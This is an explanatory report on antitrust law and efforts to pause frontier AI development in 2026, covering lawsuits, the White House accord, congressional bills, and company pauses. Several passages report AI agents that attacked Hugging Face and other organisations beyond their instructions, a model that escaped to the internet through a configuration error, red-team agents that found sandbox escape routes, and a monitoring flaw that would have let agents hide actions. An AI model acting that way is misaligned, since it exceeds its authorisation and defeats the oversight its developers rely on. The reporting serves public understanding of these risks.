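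Oil companies could not lawfully have done the same on their own. In 1935 several large ones organised a programme to buy up surplus gasoline, much of it made from hot oil, to keep it from depressing the price. Some officials knew of the programme and had encouraged similar efforts. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the officials' knowledge and encouragement gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme. Three years later, in *Parker v. Brown*, it held that the Sherman Act did not forbid California from limiting its farmers' sales of raisins. Together, the two cases mean that a state government can order a limit on competition that companies may not arrange privately, even with an official's encouragement.

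### Which versions of a pause are most exposed

Felstead applies this law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe.

| Version | Legal exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Companies sign with a common auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Companies promise each other to pause | High | A court could treat it as a plain limit on output |
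| A statute orders the pause | Very low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a private pause work also increase its legal risk. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would help deter cheating, but Felstead points out that they would also establish that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but members would also find it harder to tell when someone had broken it.

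Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract. A company that lost its deposit for training in secret could argue that the whole agreement was unlawful and ask for its money back. The deposit would then deter secret training much less than its size suggests.

An arrangement with a common auditor would be the best private option, but a court could still see it as a single agreement made through the auditor. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Without direct evidence that they had agreed with each other, the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it.

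### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers brought such a claim before any joint pause began. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok nationwide.

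The claim rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies' AI businesses endorsed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs said competition made it too hard for one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

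The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest on similar behaviour alone. Several executives may praise the same essay because they all find it convincing. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs more, since Amodei publicly invited his rivals to act together and they publicly responded. But the film distributors in that case had changed their contracts. An AI company that endorsed pacing and kept training at full speed would have given the plaintiffs little evidence of either an agreement or a loss.

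A real pause would make the case much stronger. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a six-month pause reduced the service's value by a tenth. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Any one of the four might have to pay the whole sum, because antitrust defendants have no general right to make each other contribute. The largest developers could afford that, but claims from business customers might be far larger. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court would discourage companies even if they expected to win.

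The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case by invoking arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). In mid-November the case was still a proposed class action against all four companies.

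### Does a pause need a waiver?

Amodei's essay asked the American government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Business Today reports that the three companies were also working on an industry standards body.

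OpenAI is probably right about safety talks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber attacks without breaking antitrust law, and warnings about dangerous behaviour in models are closely similar. However, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies that all promise to stop training until they have fixed a flaw are limiting output, which goes beyond sharing information.

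Officials have been more willing to offer labs meetings than immunity. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. The department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would help, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

The request may also have been broader than Amodei's wording suggests. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

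Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust waiver a ruse in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and argue that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure until Washington provides real leadership. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, likewise says that antitrust law already permits genuine work on safety and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. This is a good objection to a waiver for safety talks, but a weaker one to a waiver for a pause, because a company that makes its own product safe can still suffer from a rival's accident. A joint pause would need either a narrow exemption or a law that orders it.

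Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before. In July 1961 a federal judge blocked a contract under which professional football teams sold their television rights together. By the end of September, Congress had passed the Sports Broadcasting Act, which allowed such contracts. Professional teams have sold national rights jointly ever since. The NCAA's television plan had no such protection, and the NCAA lost in court in 1984. An exemption for AI could similarly cover one kind of agreement, such as a pause that an independent auditor starts and that ends after a set time. But it would only permit companies to join, so a company that wanted to keep training could still refuse, as the owners in East Texas did.

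### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of its promises, as CNA reports.

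| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

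These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards, so six companies could meet every deadline and still follow six different sets of rules. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, so a signatory might face a case for lying about having an auditor, but probably not for openly missing a deadline.

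The accord also gives the companies no legal protection for a joint pause. It contains no agreement to slow down, and under *Socony-Vacuum* an official's encouragement would not have made such an agreement lawful. In that respect the companies are in the same position as the oil industry in 1929, which had a plan for restraint but no authority to adopt it.

### Bills in Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI by early December 2026. Much of the debate concerned pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

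The most developed House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a change that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but she had not yet released the full text.

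Audits and incident reports could shorten the time it takes to detect violations of a later pause. They would not require anyone to stop training, so a joint pause would still need separate legal authority.

The November elections made federal legislation more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

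*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves and opposes anything that might hinder the industry. A binding pause therefore looks unlikely unless he changes his mind or a serious accident changes many Republicans' minds. Audits and disclosure have a better chance. State legislatures can act in the meantime, but a developer could move its training out of any single state that did, which is the same difficulty Texas had before 1935.

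### Who would write the rules

Critics of regulation fear that the largest AI companies would write the rules to protect themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares their plans to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

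Townhall also argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can easily afford and a start-up cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but a critic could still doubt its independence.

Safety bodies have favoured incumbents before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code many American states and cities adopt, considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers. Texas also favoured some producers when it set oil quotas.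 It exempted the least productive wells and based quotas partly on the number of wells, so owners drilled thousands that nobody needed. An AI rule that gave each company an equal quota might encourage companies to split up.

Amodei replies that regulation works best because it also covers frontier companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. That answers the objection about a private cartel, but not the objection that incumbents would shape the regulation. A high threshold answers the second objection better because it exempts most start-ups. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. A $5 million audit would add 9%, which is a burden but would rarely keep out a company able to pay for the run.

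A pause is harder to defend on these grounds than an audit because it stops challengers from overtaking whichever company is ahead when it begins. Besides setting an expiry date and appointing independent judges, the law could limit this advantage by letting smaller companies train up to a published limit and having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. Companies that want a pause for safety should be able to accept these terms, so a company's response to them would be better evidence of its motives than its request for a waiver.

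## How AI developers' promises to hold back have fared

A company that pauses on its own breaks no antitrust law, so AI developers have always been free to hold back individually. Many have said they favour restraint, but these statements don't bind them. A few have stopped some of their work, although each could restart whenever it liked. A joint pause would need somebody who could hold each company to it.

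### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

The open letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. They named no inspector and no penalty. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so at first the company was doing roughly what the signers wanted, though it had not agreed to anything. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new developer, xAI, in July.

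In September 2023, as the six months ran out, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without them. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

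Anthropic said it withdrew the pledge because, if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Critics concluded that a company keeps a voluntary promise only until it becomes expensive, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Both Anthropic and its critics may be right. Anthropic never announced a halt in training under the pledge during the 29 months it stood, so it was untested when the company withdrew it. But a pause by a company in second place doesn't slow the frontier, so a promise that applies only to a leader applies where it could help most. Its weakness is that Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

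Anthropic also held back more than it had promised to. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic was accepting a considerable commercial loss in the same month that it removed its pledge. It could still use Mythos internally, however, so the delay slowed sales more than research.

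### What the companies said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, CNA reported. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

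The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments some of them added. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement could attract more than 1,200 signatures because it left open almost every question a working agreement would have to settle.

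OpenAI responded in July that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". On 12 September, its chief executive said that the time had come. That morning Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of research on present models could greatly reduce the risk.

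*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour, Altman after two and a half hours and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, after nine. In short posts, Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. None of them named a limit or a starting date. Amodei had made agreement easier by explaining that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

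Altman did back his stance with one decision that might cost OpenAI money. He said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had wanted rules only to protect their position.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should make its own products safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This is some evidence that a company will hold back without an agreement when it is worried about its own product. But if the other four companies paused, Meta would still be a powerful developer outside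 the agreement.

### A standards body without legal powers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a common standards body when Amodei's essay came out, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Hassabis, who had proposed in July that an American organisation test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

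By late September the three companies had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about running it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its likely tasks as setting standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that ignored its standards.

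Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a government commission. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires firms that trade with the public to belong. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a developer that the authority expelled could keep training models.

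Such a body might still help prepare for a pause by agreeing on common tests and certifying auditors whom all its members trust, which a later agreement could use. It does not appear to have launched by early December. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A body with only three founding members would have trouble rebutting that charge, and it would leave out Meta and xAI.

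### OpenAI's pauses

The AI developers that have actually held back have done so individually. None of the five cases in the table depended on a rival also holding back, and in each case the company decided for itself when to continue.

| Restraint in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Sales, then smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Mainly OpenAI |
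| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Sales and new releases | 11 days | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | Releases of other models | Permanent, but a successor came out after 50 days | Anyone, as far as sales were concerned |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training and sales | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic |
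| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Sales and work on existing models | At least six weeks | Anthropic and probably METR |

The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It started the large run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

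On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That day an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before resuming training on 1 October.

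OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused because it believed OpenAI was still holding back could therefore have lost three weeks, twice the length of OpenAI's pause. There was no agreement for the delay to damage, but members of a joint pause would need to hear of a restart on the day it happened.

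Outsiders could check only part of the repair work. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the fixes.

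OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to observe, since customers could see that the model was not on sale. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the release on 28 September over concerns its own researchers had raised. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Abandoning a finished model a few weeks before its planned release must have been expensive, so this is probably the clearest case of OpenAI giving something up.

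The gap lasted only until 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks. OpenAI also added filters for risky requests about computer security. These make it harder for customers to misuse the model, but the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra had been the model's own behaviour, so the filters alone don't show that OpenAI had solved it.

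OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act in all three cases. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and further break-ins could bring lawsuits and stricter laws. Like the drop in accidents under Responsible Care, the pauses show that a company will act against a danger to its own business, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that fell mainly on others.

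### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had also held back after an incident. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cyber evaluations. A month later it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of this kind and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, to improve its models' alignment and better protect their weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. It would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also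 moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. Anthropic wanted other companies to follow, but unlike the pause it discussed in June, this delay did not depend on their doing so.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus.

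METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could answer part of this objection. METR could settle most of the dispute about dates with a short statement in January saying when the run began and whether an earlier plan was to start in November. It would find it much harder to say whether six weeks was long enough, because Anthropic has published no standard that its security must meet before pretraining starts.

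How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is also uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but if the AI Futures Project is right that the postponement slows progress by only two or three days, Anthropic gave up very little. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The rise gives no sign that they feared it either. Moving 100 skilled people to safety work may matter more than the six-week delay.

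Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this and then stop. The promise is weaker than the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, which at least tied a halt to particular abilities and safeguards.

### What the companies released in the meantime

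OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced at least ten models in the ten weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI's list dates its releases up to 26 October, and Tech Trenches dates Anthropic's.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Restraint at the same company |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Third day of its training pause |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | None announced |
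| 29 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | Tenth day of the pause, and one day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access | None announced |
| 26 October | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra | None announced |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Pretraining of the next model postponed |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | None announced |

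These releases do not prove that the companies were insincere. Developers finish most of a model's training months before it goes on sale, so a slowdown that began in September would show up mainly in 2027's models. Some releases also did more to lower prices than to improve on the best existing models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents both models as faster, more affordable ways to do what Astra could already do.

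But the dates do show how little the pauses interfered with business. OpenAI released three models during the 11 days when it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models. On 23 September, the day after the first two came out, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. The pauses tested only whether a company would interrupt its research for a few weeks. A long joint pause might also require it to accept losing customers to a rival that kept going.

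METR's measurements would be a better guide than the number of releases. If METR repeated its November study of Anthropic in 2027 and found that the pace had fallen by more than the wide margin of error, that would be good evidence of real restraint.

### Could anyone order a developer to stop?

As of early December 2026, no coordinating body had the power to order several frontier developers to stop training. The planned standards authority did not yet exist. The White House accord grants no such power, and embedded evaluators can report their findings but cannot halt a training run. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, written by a group King Charles had convened. The principles call on developers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King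 Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they are not meant to shape future regulation.

Governments and courts have some narrower powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, which would stop sales there but not training in America. A court can also restrain a single company, though its rivals could carry on. Florida has asked for limits on OpenAI's future model development as part of a lawsuit about child safety, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

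The American government has shown it can influence several developers with a request. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and others to withhold their latest models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangers, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed its request after the British AI minister lobbied against it, according to Coates in *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*. Although this request reduced outside scrutiny, it suggests that a president who wanted a pause could get a good deal of cooperation before Congress passed any law, but a company that refused would face no clear penalty.

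Anthropic has proposed two different legal powers to stop a model. Under a draft bill that became public in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge for a halt, Tech Trenches reports. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That power could be used in an emergency, but it would rarely allow the government to stop a training run whose dangers were still uncertain. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for a broader power to block training, but he named no bill that would create it.
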